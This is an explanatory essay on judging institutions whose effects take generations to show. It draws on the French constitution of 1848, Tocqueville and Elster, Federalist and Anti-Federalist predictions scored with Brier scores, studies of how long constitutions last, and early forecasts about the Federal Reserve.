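# Advising on institutional choices whose merits take generations to judge

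## Why some institutions cannot be judged when they are chosen

An institution is a lasting set of rules that assigns powers and duties, such as a constitution, a central bank or the right to vote. Societies adopt institutions because of what people expect from them, but the results can take generations to appear, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Drafters, legislators and voters still have to choose, and they look for advice from scholars, foreign experience and now AI systems.

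France faced a choice of this sort in 1848. After a revolution in February overthrew King Louis-Philippe, a newly elected assembly wrote a constitution for a republic and had to decide whether all adult men or the assembly itself should choose the president. De Luna (1999), in *France: Constitution of 1848*, recounts that the members defeated a proposal for election by the assembly, although Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, nephew of the emperor Napoleon, was by then a serious candidate. They did include precautions against a presidential coup and a ban on immediate re-election. Bonaparte won 5,434,226 votes that December, or 74 percent (Fondation Napoléon, *The 1848 Presidential Election*, 2016), and overthrew the republic three years later.

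Alexis de Tocqueville, already famous for *Democracy in America*, sat on the drafting committee. He recalled in his memoirs that the committee barely discussed the matter. He had felt sure that president and assembly would fight and that the republic would eventually fall, but he could not tell which side would win. He may have remembered more foresight than he had, since Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville and Bastiat on the 1848 Revolution in Paris* notes that he wrote the memoirs in 1850 and 1851, when Bonaparte was already president. But The Spectator reported on 28 June 1851, before the coup, that he thought the constitution faulty and wanted a revision "as the only means of safety". By then he also considered the ban on re-election, which was partly his own work, a bad mistake.

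### Uncertainty, forecasts and scores

A fire insurer faces risk: it does not know which house will burn, but it can estimate the probability from long records. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model linking choice to outcome, or on how to value the outcomes. The French drafters disagreed about the model. Dufaure, a lawyer on the committee, held that a president with a popular mandate would dominate a legislature split into two chambers, so France needed a single strong chamber. Tocqueville replied that a president and a single chamber, with no third power to arbitrate, would struggle until one destroyed the other.

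When we don't know how likely each outcome is, we can't solve the problem by treating every possibility as equally likely, because the resulting probabilities depend on how we count the possibilities. The social theorist Jon Elster gives an example in a footnote to *The possibility of rational politics* (1987). A man came to three roads, two going up the mountain and one down into the valley, and took one of them. The chance that he went up is one half if "up" and "down" are equally likely, but two thirds if each road is equally likely. The facts give us no reason to prefer either way of counting.

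Unawareness is a different problem. It means that people have not thought of some outcomes at all, and so have given them no probability. According to Tocqueville, nobody was thinking of Bonaparte when the committee first voted for popular election. After he won a seat in the assembly in early June, the members began to worry, and they could at least argue about how likely he was to win a popular election.

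A state forecast predicts what the world will be like at a later date. One example is "the republic will fall within five years," which anybody could have checked by the end of 1853. An effect forecast predicts the difference a choice makes, as in "the republic is more likely to fall if the people elect the president than if the assembly does." Checking it requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the other choice been made. Perhaps the assembly would have picked General Cavaignac, the premier whom Bonaparte defeated, and the republic would have survived. Perhaps Bonaparte would have come to power another way. De Luna reports that some historians think the constitution made conflict inevitable, but that is a judgement about a counterfactual nobody could observe. Tocqueville's state forecast came true, but whether the assembly chose wrongly remains open. People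 who choose institutions want effect forecasts, while most of the forecasts that anyone can score are state forecasts.

The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. *On Constitutional Design* (Goodin 1997) quotes the Victorian jurist Dicey, who mocked the French for writing supposedly immutable constitutions that lasted about ten years each. If the risk of collapse is a constant one in ten each year, the chance of collapse within four years is about 34 percent. Dicey wrote a generation later, so an advisor in 1848 would have had a somewhat different count. Such a figure is a good reason to doubt promises of permanence, but it doesn't help the assembly choose between its two options because it applies to both.

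Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster says "70 percent" on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events should happen. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability, and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who knows nothing can get 0.25 by always saying 50 percent. Someone who says 90 percent ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09. If they are right only six times, they average 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

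Constitutional drafters get almost no practice at their task. In *Constitution-Making*, Horowitz observes that they have never done it before and will not do it again. He adds that their successors repeat the same mistakes because they rarely have a record of the experience to draw on. Studies that score experts on other long-range questions can only partly make up for this lack of experience.

### Comparing institutions as going concerns

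Early evidence about an institution can also be misleading, a problem that more practice would not solve. Elster (1988), in *Consequences of constitutional choice*, finds this argument in Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville wanted to evaluate democracy against aristocracy and monarchy, and Elster says that local, partial, short-term and transitional effects are not an adequate basis for doing so. Elster gives examples in a later lecture, *Causale verklaringspatronen in Tocquevilles De la démocratie en Amérique* (1991).

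Local effects are those that appear when a few people adopt a practice in a society that otherwise rejects it. Aristocratic families noticed that the rare marriages for love ended badly, and concluded that marrying for love was dangerous. Tocqueville objected, among other things, that couples who defied convention met hostility from friends and relatives, which soured the marriage and would vanish if everyone married for love. Such people also tended to be violent or adventurous, and were seldom happy whatever they did. The first problem is caused by being an exception and the second by self-selection, and both make the results of a rare practice a poor guide to its results when everyone adopts it.

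Looking at one effect in isolation is misleading because an institution may also remedy the faults it causes. Tocqueville noted that more fires broke out in the United States than in Europe, for lack of organised prevention, but that neighbours arrived quickly and usually put them out faster. Similarly, love marriages would be risky for women whom society kept ignorant and secluded, but democracies educated women and gave them time to get to know their suitors.

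An institution's effects can also change over time. Tocqueville thought that a democracy did each thing less well than an enlightened despot would, but that it did more things in the long run. He thought its public spending was higher than an absolute monarchy's, but that its citizens' resources grew faster than their taxes. In Elster's reading, Tocqueville holds that democracies do well in an acute crisis because they can mobilise enthusiasm, poorly over the middle term because they plan badly, and well again over the long term. If that is right, the effect changes sign twice, and an evaluation after ten years could be a worse guide to the long-term effect than one after ten months.

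Transitional effects come from the change of regime, not from the new regime itself. Masters and servants resent each other while a society is becoming democratic, but respect each other as equals once it has settled. A free press is dangerous at first and harmless later. Mistaking transitional effects for effects of the new regime can make it look worse or better than it is. In 1848 Tocqueville complained that a book on the evils of Swiss democracy should have been titled *On the Democratic Revolution in Switzerland*. French science advanced brilliantly while the old feudal society was collapsing, and Tocqueville credited the revolution, not democracy.

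All of this leads to one rule: compare an institution with its rival as a going concern, once habits and expectations have adjusted to each. Elster calls a society "in equilibrium" when the attitudes that its institutions produce in turn sustain those institutions and one another. Between the old equilibrium and the new one lies an awkward period in which new rules coexist with old attitudes, and most of the early evidence comes from that period. (The orderly scheme is Elster's. In his later book *Alexis de Tocqueville, the First Social Scientist* he denies that the Tocqueville of *Democracy in America* was a systematic thinker at all.)

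The rule depends on a new equilibrium that may never arrive. Elster writes M = f(S, E), where M stands for the attitudes that would eventually settle, S for the institutions and E for outside influences such as technology and international politics. If M is sensitive to E, and E changes faster than actual attitudes can adjust, M keeps shifting before they reach it. Shortly before his death in 1859, Tocqueville noted that four times in his life he had heard people say that the new French society had taken its final form. For an institution meant to last a century, the going concern may then be an idealisation. It is still useful for spotting bad inferences, but much less so for predicting what people will experience.

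### Should justice decide instead?

Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, argues that nobody can predict these settled effects well enough to choose by them. Social scientists cannot predict them from theory because their theories are partial and work only when other things stay constant. Other things stay roughly constant if the change is small and the period short. After a large reform everything starts to change, and a government is "acting in a fog, unable to see more than a few steps ahead".

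Elster argues that experience cannot settle the matter either, and he considers several forms of trial and error. Reformers might introduce a package one measure at a time, but measures that depend on each other can fail when tried separately even if they would succeed together. Reformers might instead try a change in a few places, such as by moving a handful of firms to workers' ownership. But those firms may attract unusually dedicated or unusually unstable workers, and banks may refuse them credit or sympathisers may rescue them, so the results would be weak evidence of how an economy made up of such firms would perform. Reformers might also watch only the first few years, but early results would again reflect transitional and short-term effects. Only large, long experiments would be informative, and Elster doubts that citizens would agree to undergo them for such distant and uncertain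 benefits.

Elster thinks justice does move people. He argues that movements with a conception of justice carried the main reforms of the previous hundred years, and that people who see a reform as fundamentally just will put up with the hardships of transition. His clearest example is the vote for women. He says that no party pushed it through to advance women's economic interests, and that women found exclusion degrading in itself. He adds a publicity condition, which is that a government should not adopt any policy that works only if the government hides it. Restricting the vote to the competent breaks this condition, since one cannot coherently try to make people understand that they are incapable of understanding. A companion chapter, Elster (1988), in *Arguments for constitutional choice*, attacks the idea that a country may count on reaching full democracy by abolishing democracy for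 a while, because this commits a certain and immediate wrong for a benefit that is only a long-range forecast.

This argument contains two claims that need different support. The first is that justice ought to decide when consequences are obscure. The second is that reforms succeed when people perceive them as just, which is a prediction about how institutions fare. Elster makes such predictions freely. He wrote that four of five current proposals for economic reform had no chance of adoption because they lacked a simple appeal to justice. One was a Swedish plan for funds that would buy company shares on behalf of wage earners. But a footnote in the journal version mentions "the proposal finally adopted", which differed in some respects from the versions he had discussed. If the altered plan counts as the same proposal, "no chance" gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. He also expected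 arguments from justice to wear down resistance to workers' control, but that prediction can't be scored because he said nobody could predict the timing.

Elster argues that we cannot predict whether a large institutional change will do more good than harm in the long run. He grants that small changes have foreseeable effects over short periods, and that predictable effects should count in the choice between political systems. He also grants that incremental planning is a good way to avoid disasters, but complains that it avoids many valuable reforms too. His argument still leaves room for forecasts between these extremes, such as that one particular mechanism will cause trouble within a few years, as Tocqueville did when he expected a fight between president and assembly. Goodin is more hopeful than Elster about designing institutions, and holds that good general principles of design make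 good outcomes far more likely, though still far from certain.

Judging institutions by whether they are just also requires prediction. Kornhauser points out in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions* that we need a theory of how people will behave within institutions even to say which ones justice requires. Some writers hope that uncertainty will produce fair rules, because people who cannot tell where their own interests will lie in fifty years have reason to choose what is good for the average citizen. Goodin finds this logic compelling but the evidence surprisingly thin. He knows of only one speech in the records of the 1787 Philadelphia Convention that comes close to this reasoning, and the speaker was worried about the delegates' children.

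Often neither option is clearly more just. Elster's best case for deciding by justice is the vote, where one option insults the people it excludes, and a speculative forecast of bad results seems a poor reason to keep excluding them. In the French choice of 1848, however, every adult man would have had an equal say under either rule, directly or through his representatives. Tocqueville eventually spoke in the assembly for popular election, the option he considered dangerous, arguing mainly that the nation had been promised this right and could no longer be refused it. He later regretted the speech. Where both options are tolerably just, which must be common in questions about chambers, terms of office and central banks, an advisor has to rely on partial predictions and be honest about how partial they are.

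An advisor first frames the question as a comparison between named options, then looks at past cases and checks how well experts predicted their outcomes. Before writing the advice, the advisor also works out what evidence will arrive and when, how to state the remaining uncertainty, and how the options compare given that uncertainty. If the advisor is an AI system, somebody should test it on past choices before relying on it.

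## What framers and critics foresaw about constitutions

In September 1787 a convention in Philadelphia proposed replacing the loose confederation of thirteen American states with a national government, and the states argued over the plan for most of the next year. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended it in essays, later collected as *The Federalist*, under the shared pen name Publius. A leading opponent in New York, whose identity historians still dispute, wrote as Brutus. He told readers in *Brutus I* that their decision would affect "the happiness and misery of generations yet unborn". Both sides made predictions specific enough to check against the more than two centuries of history since.

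These were campaign essays, so the writers had reason to sound more certain than they were. They also gave no numerical probabilities, so calculating a Brier score requires guessing what probabilities their words implied. Often the fairest verdict on a prediction is simply "hit", "miss" or "disputed".

### Faction and the first parties

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison addressed an old objection to popular government, that majorities oppress minorities. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, united by a shared passion or interest that runs against other people's rights or the lasting good of the community. He thought a free country would always have factions, because people differ in their opinions and above all in their property. The majority can vote down a minority faction. To guard against a majority faction, which cannot be outvoted, Madison proposed a large republic.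 It would contain more interests, so a majority would be less likely to share a motive for oppression. Even if one did, its members would find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison with each other". Leaders might inflame a single state, but he thought they could not "spread a general conflagration through the other States".

Madison expected the variety of religious sects to stop any one of them from capturing the national government. None has, though the First Amendment is part of the reason. His expectations about political organisation were less accurate. According to the chronology in Madison's *Writings, vol. 6 (1790-1802)*, he published his first essay in the *National Gazette*, an opposition newspaper, on 21 November 1791, one day short of four years after *The Federalist 10*. By 1800 two national parties were fighting for the presidency, and Madison was a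 leader of one of them. Newspapers and party committees had made it much easier for scattered people to discover their strength and act together.

The Civil War, which began in 1861, exposed a danger that Brutus had seen and Madison had not. Brutus argued that the people of a republic should have similar manners, sentiments and interests, and that the American states differed too much in climate, products and customs. Representatives of one part would be "continually striving against those of the other". Madison's remedy for faction works when a country has many interests that cut across one another, but slavery divided them into two regional blocs.

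Madison also predicted that a large republic would oppress minorities less than small ones would. Whether he was right is still disputed, because nobody can observe how thirteen separate republics would have treated minorities over the same period. His defenders can point out that a national party has to be a broad coalition, which limits what it can agree to do to anyone. They can also point out that southern states disenfranchised Black citizens after the Civil War and that national institutions eventually stopped them. Critics can reply that the same institutions had earlier helped slaveholders recapture people who escaped, and that they took most of a century to act against disenfranchisement.

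### Hamilton's electors

Each state would appoint electors for the single task of choosing the president. Hamilton, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 68*, expected a small group of well-informed people to deliberate better than the general public. They would meet in their own states, so that passions in one group would not spread to the others. Members of Congress and federal office-holders could not serve, and the electors would disperse after voting, which would leave conspirators and foreign powers little time to corrupt them. He concluded that it was "a moral certainty" that every president would be eminently qualified.

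The electors stopped deliberating almost at once. In 1796, the first contested election, most of them voted for a party's candidate. In 1800 party discipline was so tight that Thomas Jefferson and his running mate Aaron Burr tied on 73 votes each, and the House of Representatives took 36 ballots to choose between them. The Twelfth Amendment of 1804 then made electors vote separately for president and vice-president. Hardly anybody disputes that this part of the forecast had visibly failed within about a dozen years. Hamilton had written that the electoral scheme was almost the only important part of the plan to escape severe criticism, so an advisor shouldn't take a lack of objections as a sign that a mechanism will work.

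His claim about the quality of presidents is much harder to score, since people's judgements of presidents follow their politics. The word "never" is a problem in any case, because confidence about each election does not justify the same confidence about a long run of them. Suppose that "moral certainty" meant a 99 percent chance of a qualified president at each election. The chance of getting one every time over the sixty elections from 1788 to 2024 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent.

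Elster reports in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* that Madison told the convention he liked direct election of the president by the people best, even though it would cost his own region influence because enslaved people would not count toward its share of the vote. The convention chose another method, so we can't observe whether direct election would have produced better presidents.

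### Whether the states would disappear

Brutus predicted in his first essay that the proposed Constitution would "certainly and infallibly" end in consolidation, meaning a single national government that had absorbed the states. He argued that Congress could make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers, and that those laws would override state laws. Congress could also levy any tax it liked, while the states could not tax imports without its consent. That would leave the states with direct taxes, which raise little money, and Congress could levy those too. The states would dwindle for lack of revenue, and their remaining power would "very soon be annihilated" except where the national government needed it.

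All fifty states still have legislatures and courts, and they still collect taxes. If "certainly" means a probability of 1, Brutus gets the worst possible Brier score. His timing was also wrong. The federal government levied no internal taxes from 1817 until the Civil War, so the competition that was supposed to deprive the states of revenue did not take place. But he was right about the direction. The federal government grew enormously after the Sixteenth Amendment allowed it an income tax in 1913, and again in the 1930s. Whether people call Brutus a prophet or an alarmist usually depends on whether they judge him by the direction or the end point.

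He also argued from a base rate, writing that history had no example of a free republic anywhere near the size of the United States and that the Greek and Roman republics had become tyrannies when they expanded. The count was fair, but none of his cases had elected representatives governing a large territory, the feature Madison relied on. The American republic survived its growth across a continent, but nearly four million people were enslaved in it by 1860, so whether it was a "free" republic for its first seventy years is part of the dispute.

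### The courts

Hamilton and Brutus agreed that judges would strike down laws that conflicted with the constitution, but disagreed about where this would lead. *Brutus XI* points out that judges would hold office for life, that no higher body could correct them, and that they would follow the "spirit" of the text where its words did not settle a question. They could therefore "mould the government, into almost any shape they please". *Brutus XII* adds that Congress would learn how far the judges would let it go and would legislate up to that limit. Brutus could not say what principles the judges would adopt, but thought that "they may, and probably will, be very liberal ones". *Brutus XV* explains why nobody would stop this. Most cases would concern private individuals, each ruling would become a precedent for the next, and national power would grow "gradually, and by insensible degrees"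 before the public noticed.

Much of what Brutus predicted happened, though unevenly. In 1803 the Supreme Court refused to apply part of an act of Congress, and in 1819 it upheld a national bank that the constitution nowhere mentions and barred Maryland from taxing it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, observe that the Court's judges have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century document, although it has no explicit provision for such review. In 1918 the Court struck down a federal law against goods made with child labour, and someone judging Brutus's predictions in 1930 would have seen a Court that often restrained Congress. The Court overruled the 1918 decision in 1941, although the relevant words of the constitution had not changed. In 1942 it let Congress regulate wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm, and Brutus looked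 far-sighted. In 1995 the Court again struck down a federal law as beyond Congress's power over commerce.

Brutus went further in his fifteenth essay and predicted that the plan's supporters would campaign to abolish the state governments as useless and burdensome. He said this would happen if the states adopted the plan without amendments or some guarantee of early ones. Ten amendments followed in 1791, so he could say that his condition never held, in which case the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

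Hamilton, in *The Federalist 78*, called the judiciary the least dangerous branch because it had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needed the executive even to carry out its rulings. This was accurate. Georgia defied an 1832 ruling that should have freed missionaries living among the Cherokee, and in 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Hamilton also said that courts could never endanger the general liberty of the people so long as they stayed separate from the other branches. But in the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. A defender might say that the judges were acting with political allies, which Hamilton had warned about, but it is hard to see what could prove the claim wrong if it allows such a flexible exception.

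### The veto Madison lost

Madison had wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws, but the Constitutional Convention rejected it by a bare majority. On 6 September 1787, before the convention finished, he wrote to Jefferson in Paris that the plan would "neither effectually answer its national object nor prevent the local mischiefs" of the state governments. He explained in a second letter, on 24 October, that he thought rejecting the veto was a serious mistake.

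Madison gave two reasons for a national veto over state laws. The first was that states would encroach on the national government. In the confederacies he knew of, from the ancient Greek leagues to the Netherlands and the German Empire, he found that members had usually defied or weakened the centre. He thought courts would be a poor substitute for a veto, because it is better to prevent a bad law than to void it later. Injured individuals might also be unable to afford an appeal, and a state willing to break national law would not readily obey a judge. The second reason was that state majorities were violating private rights. The constitution did forbid states to issue paper money or impair contracts, but Madison expected a determined legislature to find other ways to violate those rights.

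The second letter contains most of the argument that he published a month later in *The Federalist 10*. In the letter, he used it to justify giving a large republic a veto over the small ones, because the large republic would be the fairer judge. In the essay, he dropped the veto and relied on size alone. He also left out a warning he had given Jefferson, that a republic could be too large because people might then be unable to unite against oppressive rulers.

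Madison's forecast that the plan would fail to achieve its national purpose was clearly wrong by the mid-1790s, when the new government was collecting customs duties and servicing its debts. His narrower predictions were more accurate. States got around the ban on paper money by chartering banks that issued notes, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1837. Georgia's defiance of the Court in 1832 fits his doubt that states would obey judicial decrees. He also believed that "the danger of encroachments is much greater from the other side", meaning the states. That looked right when eleven of them seceded, but it looks wrong today.

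The veto might not have helped, because slaveholding states had great influence in Congress before 1861 and might have used the veto against northern laws that protected fugitives. The closest thing to a trial was the Voting Rights Act, which from 1965 to 2013 required certain states and counties, mostly southern, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Federal officials blocked hundreds of changes, which suggests that a veto in advance can stop local abuses that lawsuits reach too slowly. But the requirement covered one subject in some places under twentieth-century politics, so it is partial evidence of the kind that Tocqueville distrusted.

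### What the text left open

| Prediction | Outcome | Visible by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison: size keeps factions from combining nationally | National parties, then civil war | 1790s, 1861 | Miss; effect on minorities disputed |
| Hamilton: electors will use their own judgement | Parties took over the choice | 1796–1800 | Miss |
| Hamilton: every president will be highly qualified | No agreed standard | – | Cannot score |
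| Hamilton: courts will need the executive's help | Georgia, Little Rock | 1832 | Hit |
| Hamilton: courts will never endanger general liberty | Dred Scott | 1857 | Probable miss, disputed |
| Brutus: the states will soon wither | They survived | Early 1800s | Miss |
| Brutus: precedents will widen national power | Yes, with long reversals | 1819–1942 | Hit; extent disputed |
| Madison: without a veto, national aims will fail | The government functioned | 1790s | Miss |
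| Madison: states will evade bans and resist judges | Bank notes, Georgia | 1830s | Hit |

The three correct predictions all describe how judges or legislatures would behave when they had a certain power and a reason to use it. Most of the wrong ones describe where the whole system would end up, which is where Elster would expect foresight to fail. The exceptions are the forecasts about factions and electors, which concerned particular mechanisms. They failed because almost nobody on either side had imagined permanent national parties that would organise voters, electors and Congress together. People in 1787 knew about parties and mostly feared them, so this was only partly unawareness. These nine predictions are a small sample, and they are well known because later readers singled them out.

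Later events settled many of the questions disputed in 1787. The constitution did not say whether a state could leave the Union, and the Civil War decided that it could not. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 gave individuals national protection against their own states, but judges did not apply most of the Bill of Rights to the states until the twentieth century. Madison had told Jefferson that the states were safe partly because the national government depended on their legislatures to choose senators. Voters have chosen senators since 1913. A forecast based on the 1787 text could hardly have accounted for how people would later change the rules, sometimes by force.

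### Burke's popular general

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in November 1790, when France still had a king and its new assembly was writing a constitution. He predicted that the army would remain mutinous until "some popular general, who understands the art of conciliating the soldiery" drew everyone's attention. Soldiers would obey that general personally, making him master of the king, the assembly and the country. Napoleon Bonaparte, a 21-year-old lieutenant when the book appeared, seized power nine years later.

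The French war minister had already told the assembly that regiments were disobeying their officers. Burke added that, historically, armies had not reliably obeyed elected bodies, and argued that they would be least loyal to an assembly that lasted only two years. If the civilian authorities are weak and short-lived and soldiers need someone to follow, they are likely to turn to a commander, and Burke could argue this without knowing who the commander would be.

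Luck also helped Burke's prediction that a general would take power in France. His argument did not rely on a long European war, but the war that began in 1792 enlarged the army and made its generals famous. Two early attempts to use the army failed, although Burke's theory implied that the soldiers might follow their generals. Lafayette could not turn his troops against Paris in 1792, and Dumouriez's men refused to follow him in 1793. Neither failure counted against Burke because he had given no date. He also expected the new French departments to reject control from Paris before long. Several cities did revolt in 1793, but Paris crushed the revolts and France became more centralised than before.

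Burke's reasoning justified assigning a high probability to military rule at some point, but he was lucky to get the other details right. He also benefits from selection, because readers tend to quote the forecasts that came true. They seldom quote as a forecast Thomas Paine's statement in *Rights of Man*, his reply to Burke, that he did not believe monarchy and aristocracy would last another seven years in the enlightened countries of Europe. Paine wrote that in 1792. To learn whether observers in the 1790s had foresight, one would have to score everyone who published a prediction and count how many expected a general to take power.

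### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by trying to list every national constitution, however short-lived, in all independent states except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. A document qualified if it bore a title such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law", if its provisions made it the highest law, or if it established or suspended a legislature or executive. They considered a constitution to have ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing procedure for changing the constitution, and as a replacement if they ignored it. By this rule, the American constitution of 1787 replaced the Articles of Confederation.

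Elkins and colleagues found 792 constitutions, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. The final lifespans of those still in force are unknown. Counting a six-year-old constitution in this group as having ended at six would make lifespans look too short, and leaving it out would lose the information that it had lasted that long. A survival model handles this by estimating the risk of ending at each age from all the constitutions that reached that age. By this estimate, more than half would not last twenty years.

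The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan of a constitution at nineteen years, which is also the term after which Jefferson thought every constitution should expire. Cambridge University Press's description of the book says nine years, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate. If the median were nineteen years and the yearly risk were constant, about one constitution in forty would reach a hundred years. The real risk varies with age, and in a 2009 blog post, *Are constitutions like marriage*, Elkins compared its pattern to that of divorce among Norwegian couples.

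According to the study, wars and other crises tempt presidents and prime ministers to exceed their powers, and a constitution is more likely to survive if others will enforce the limits or if leaders can change it legally. The data fit this account. Crises raised the risk that a constitution would end, while those adopted through a legitimate process or easy to amend lasted longer, by tens of years in some cases. But these are correlations. Any constitution may have lasted in a society whose factions could agree on a widely accepted text and a relaxed amendment rule. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, extended the model to geography, diversity and historical legacies for this sort of reason. Voigt (2008), in *Explaining institutional change*, argues that formal rules take effect only when customs and informal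 norms help citizens act together against a government that breaks them. A country that copies an admired constitution without those norms may find that it has no effect. If he is right, a constitution's long life is weak evidence that its drafters were wise.

Studying only the constitutions that lasted therefore overstates their framers' foresight. If 800 drafting conventions each confidently predicted that their constitution would last a century, about twenty would be right at the constant risk above, even if none had any special insight. Historians would then study those twenty, find intelligent arguments in their papers, and naturally credit the arguments for the constitutions' survival. Testing that explanation would require checking whether the other 780 had argued less well, but few people read their papers. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995)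 puts the American constitution in the same early wave as the French and Polish constitutions of 1791. The French one lasted less than a year, and the Polish one fell after a Russian invasion. He also finds that nearly all constitutions follow a crisis, so drafters usually have to predict the long run from unusual circumstances.

Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have reached a hundred years, according to The Local's report on work by Ginsburg and Melton on Norway's constitution of 1814. That is under 2 percent, but many of the 900 were adopted less than a century ago and could not have lasted that long yet. Ginsburg and Melton credit Norway's success to how easily Norwegians can amend their constitution. If they are right, much of the credit belongs to the people who amended it.

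Survival is also a poor measure of whether the drafters' predictions came true. Chile's constitution of 1980, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlived his rule and served a democracy after heavy amendment. The American constitution appears in the data as continuously in force since 1789, despite a civil war and the fact that electors did not act as Hamilton predicted.

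## What experts foresaw about central banks and the euro

A central bank controls a country's currency, holds reserves for other banks and lends to them when depositors panic. Its proponents usually promise narrower things than the drafters of a constitution do, such as stable prices or an end to bank runs. Statisticians have measured most of these for over a century, which makes state forecasts easier to score, but not effect forecasts.

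### Two American banks and a long gap

In 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States for twenty years, as Treasury Secretary Hamilton had proposed. Madison objected in the House that the constitution gave Congress no power to charter a bank. Bordo and Wheelock (2011) recount in *The Promise and Performance of the Federal Reserve* that the First Bank soon served as a bank for other banks, but opponents alleged corruption and feared its power, and Congress let the charter lapse in 1811. The government then fought a war against Britain without a national bank. It struggled to borrow, and most state banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin. In 1816 Madison, now president, signed a twenty-year charter for a Second Bank.

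President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of that charter in July 1832, almost four years before it ran out. His message warned against leaving so much power with a few men who did not answer to the voters. Senator Daniel Webster replied that closing the Bank would force western borrowers to repay some thirty million dollars too quickly and cause widespread distress. The charter ended in 1836, and a severe panic in 1837 brought the distress Webster had forecast. Since Peter Temin's work in 1969, many economic historians have blamed the panic on flows of silver and the Bank of England's credit policy more than on Jackson, so Webster's forecast may have come true for reasons that had little to do with the veto.

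For the next 77 years the United States had no central bank, and panics recurred. By 1907 reformers blamed two features of the banking laws Congress passed in the 1860s. National banks could issue notes only if they held government bonds to back them, so the supply of currency could not grow quickly when depositors wanted cash. The laws also let banks count deposits at other banks as reserves. A country bank with $100 of deposits had to hold $15 in reserve, but it could leave $9 of that with a New York bank. The New York bank had to keep only a quarter of the $9 in cash, and it lent much of the rest to stockbrokers. When country banks wanted their money back, the New York banks called in the brokers' loans, share prices fell, and the trouble spread.

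Bordo and Wheelock identify a third weakness. Federal and state laws stopped most banks from opening branches, so the country had thousands of small banks that each depended on one town's economy. Congress tried to fix the first two weaknesses in 1913 but not this one.

### Promises and warnings in 1913

President Woodrow Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913. It provided for regional reserve banks under a board in Washington, and its main tool against panics was rediscounting. A bank that needed cash could exchange a merchant's promise to pay, which it had bought from a customer, for new currency at the reserve bank. The supply of currency would then rise and fall with demand, and depositors who knew this would have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

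Supporters of the Federal Reserve Act were very confident that it would prevent panics. Gorton and Metrick (2013), in *The Federal Reserve and Financial Regulation*, quote Senator Claude Swanson, who argued that the law made another panic impossible. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulated national banks, announced in 1914 that panics now seemed "mathematically impossible". Gorton and Metrick also quote the Act's two sponsors, Robert Owen and Carter Glass, but from books of 1919 and 1927. By then both men knew that the system's early years had passed without a panic, so their statements shouldn't count as forecasts from 1913.

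Elihu Root, a Republican senator from New York, predicted inflation but did not say when it would come. He told the Senate that the bill would create a currency that expanded easily but did not contract. He expected easy money to make businessmen optimistic, and bankers and board members to share their optimism because they were human. The boom would continue until one weak firm failed and brought down the others.

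The critics disagreed about who would control the system. Many bankers feared that a board of presidential appointees would manage credit for political ends. Charles Lindbergh, a Minnesota congressman and the aviator's father, feared that the law would give legal form to the big banks' power.

### Fifteen quiet years, then the worst panics of all

Bordo and Wheelock count no banking panics in the Federal Reserve's first fifteen years, despite a world war, a sharp recession and the failure of several thousand small banks. Gorton and Metrick make a rare attempt to check what would have happened without it. Gorton had earlier found that each panic between the Civil War and 1914 followed unexpectedly bad news about a coming recession, and that news beyond a certain threshold always brought a panic. By that rule, depositors should have panicked in June 1920. There was no general run, although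 505 banks failed in 1921. This is decent evidence that the new system worked at first, but a threshold that fits a handful of panics perfectly may not hold for others.

Federal Reserve officials then began to discourage banks from borrowing, so a bank that asked for help looked weak. By the same rule, the next panic was due in December 1929. Panics began in late 1930 and had come in several waves by March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week. The reserve banks had the power to lend but used it far too little. Bordo and Wheelock trace the failure partly to the design of 1913, which relied on the competence of whoever was in charge instead of on rules for a crisis. That design also left most small banks outside the system. Only 17 percent of the banks that failed in the 1920s had been members.

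If "mathematically impossible" means a probability of zero, the Comptroller's forecast had a perfect Brier score in 1929 and the worst possible one by 1931. An evaluator with fifteen years of data would have congratulated him. (Major panics had been 12 to 20 years apart before 1914, so fifteen quiet years were weak evidence anyway.)

Congress introduced federal deposit insurance in 1934, and the country went more than seventy years without a general panic. The Federal Reserve could not prevent the crisis of 2007 to 2009, though it lent enormous sums to contain it. In March 2023 depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators stopped the run from spreading by guaranteeing all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

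Root predicted better than the Comptroller. Prices rose by between 15 and 18 percent a year from 1917 to 1920 and then collapsed, and the boom of the later 1920s ended much as he had described. But the First World War caused much of the first episode, and economists still argue about how far easy money caused the second. Most of them also think that the Federal Reserve made the Depression worse by letting the money supply shrink, which is the opposite of what Root feared.

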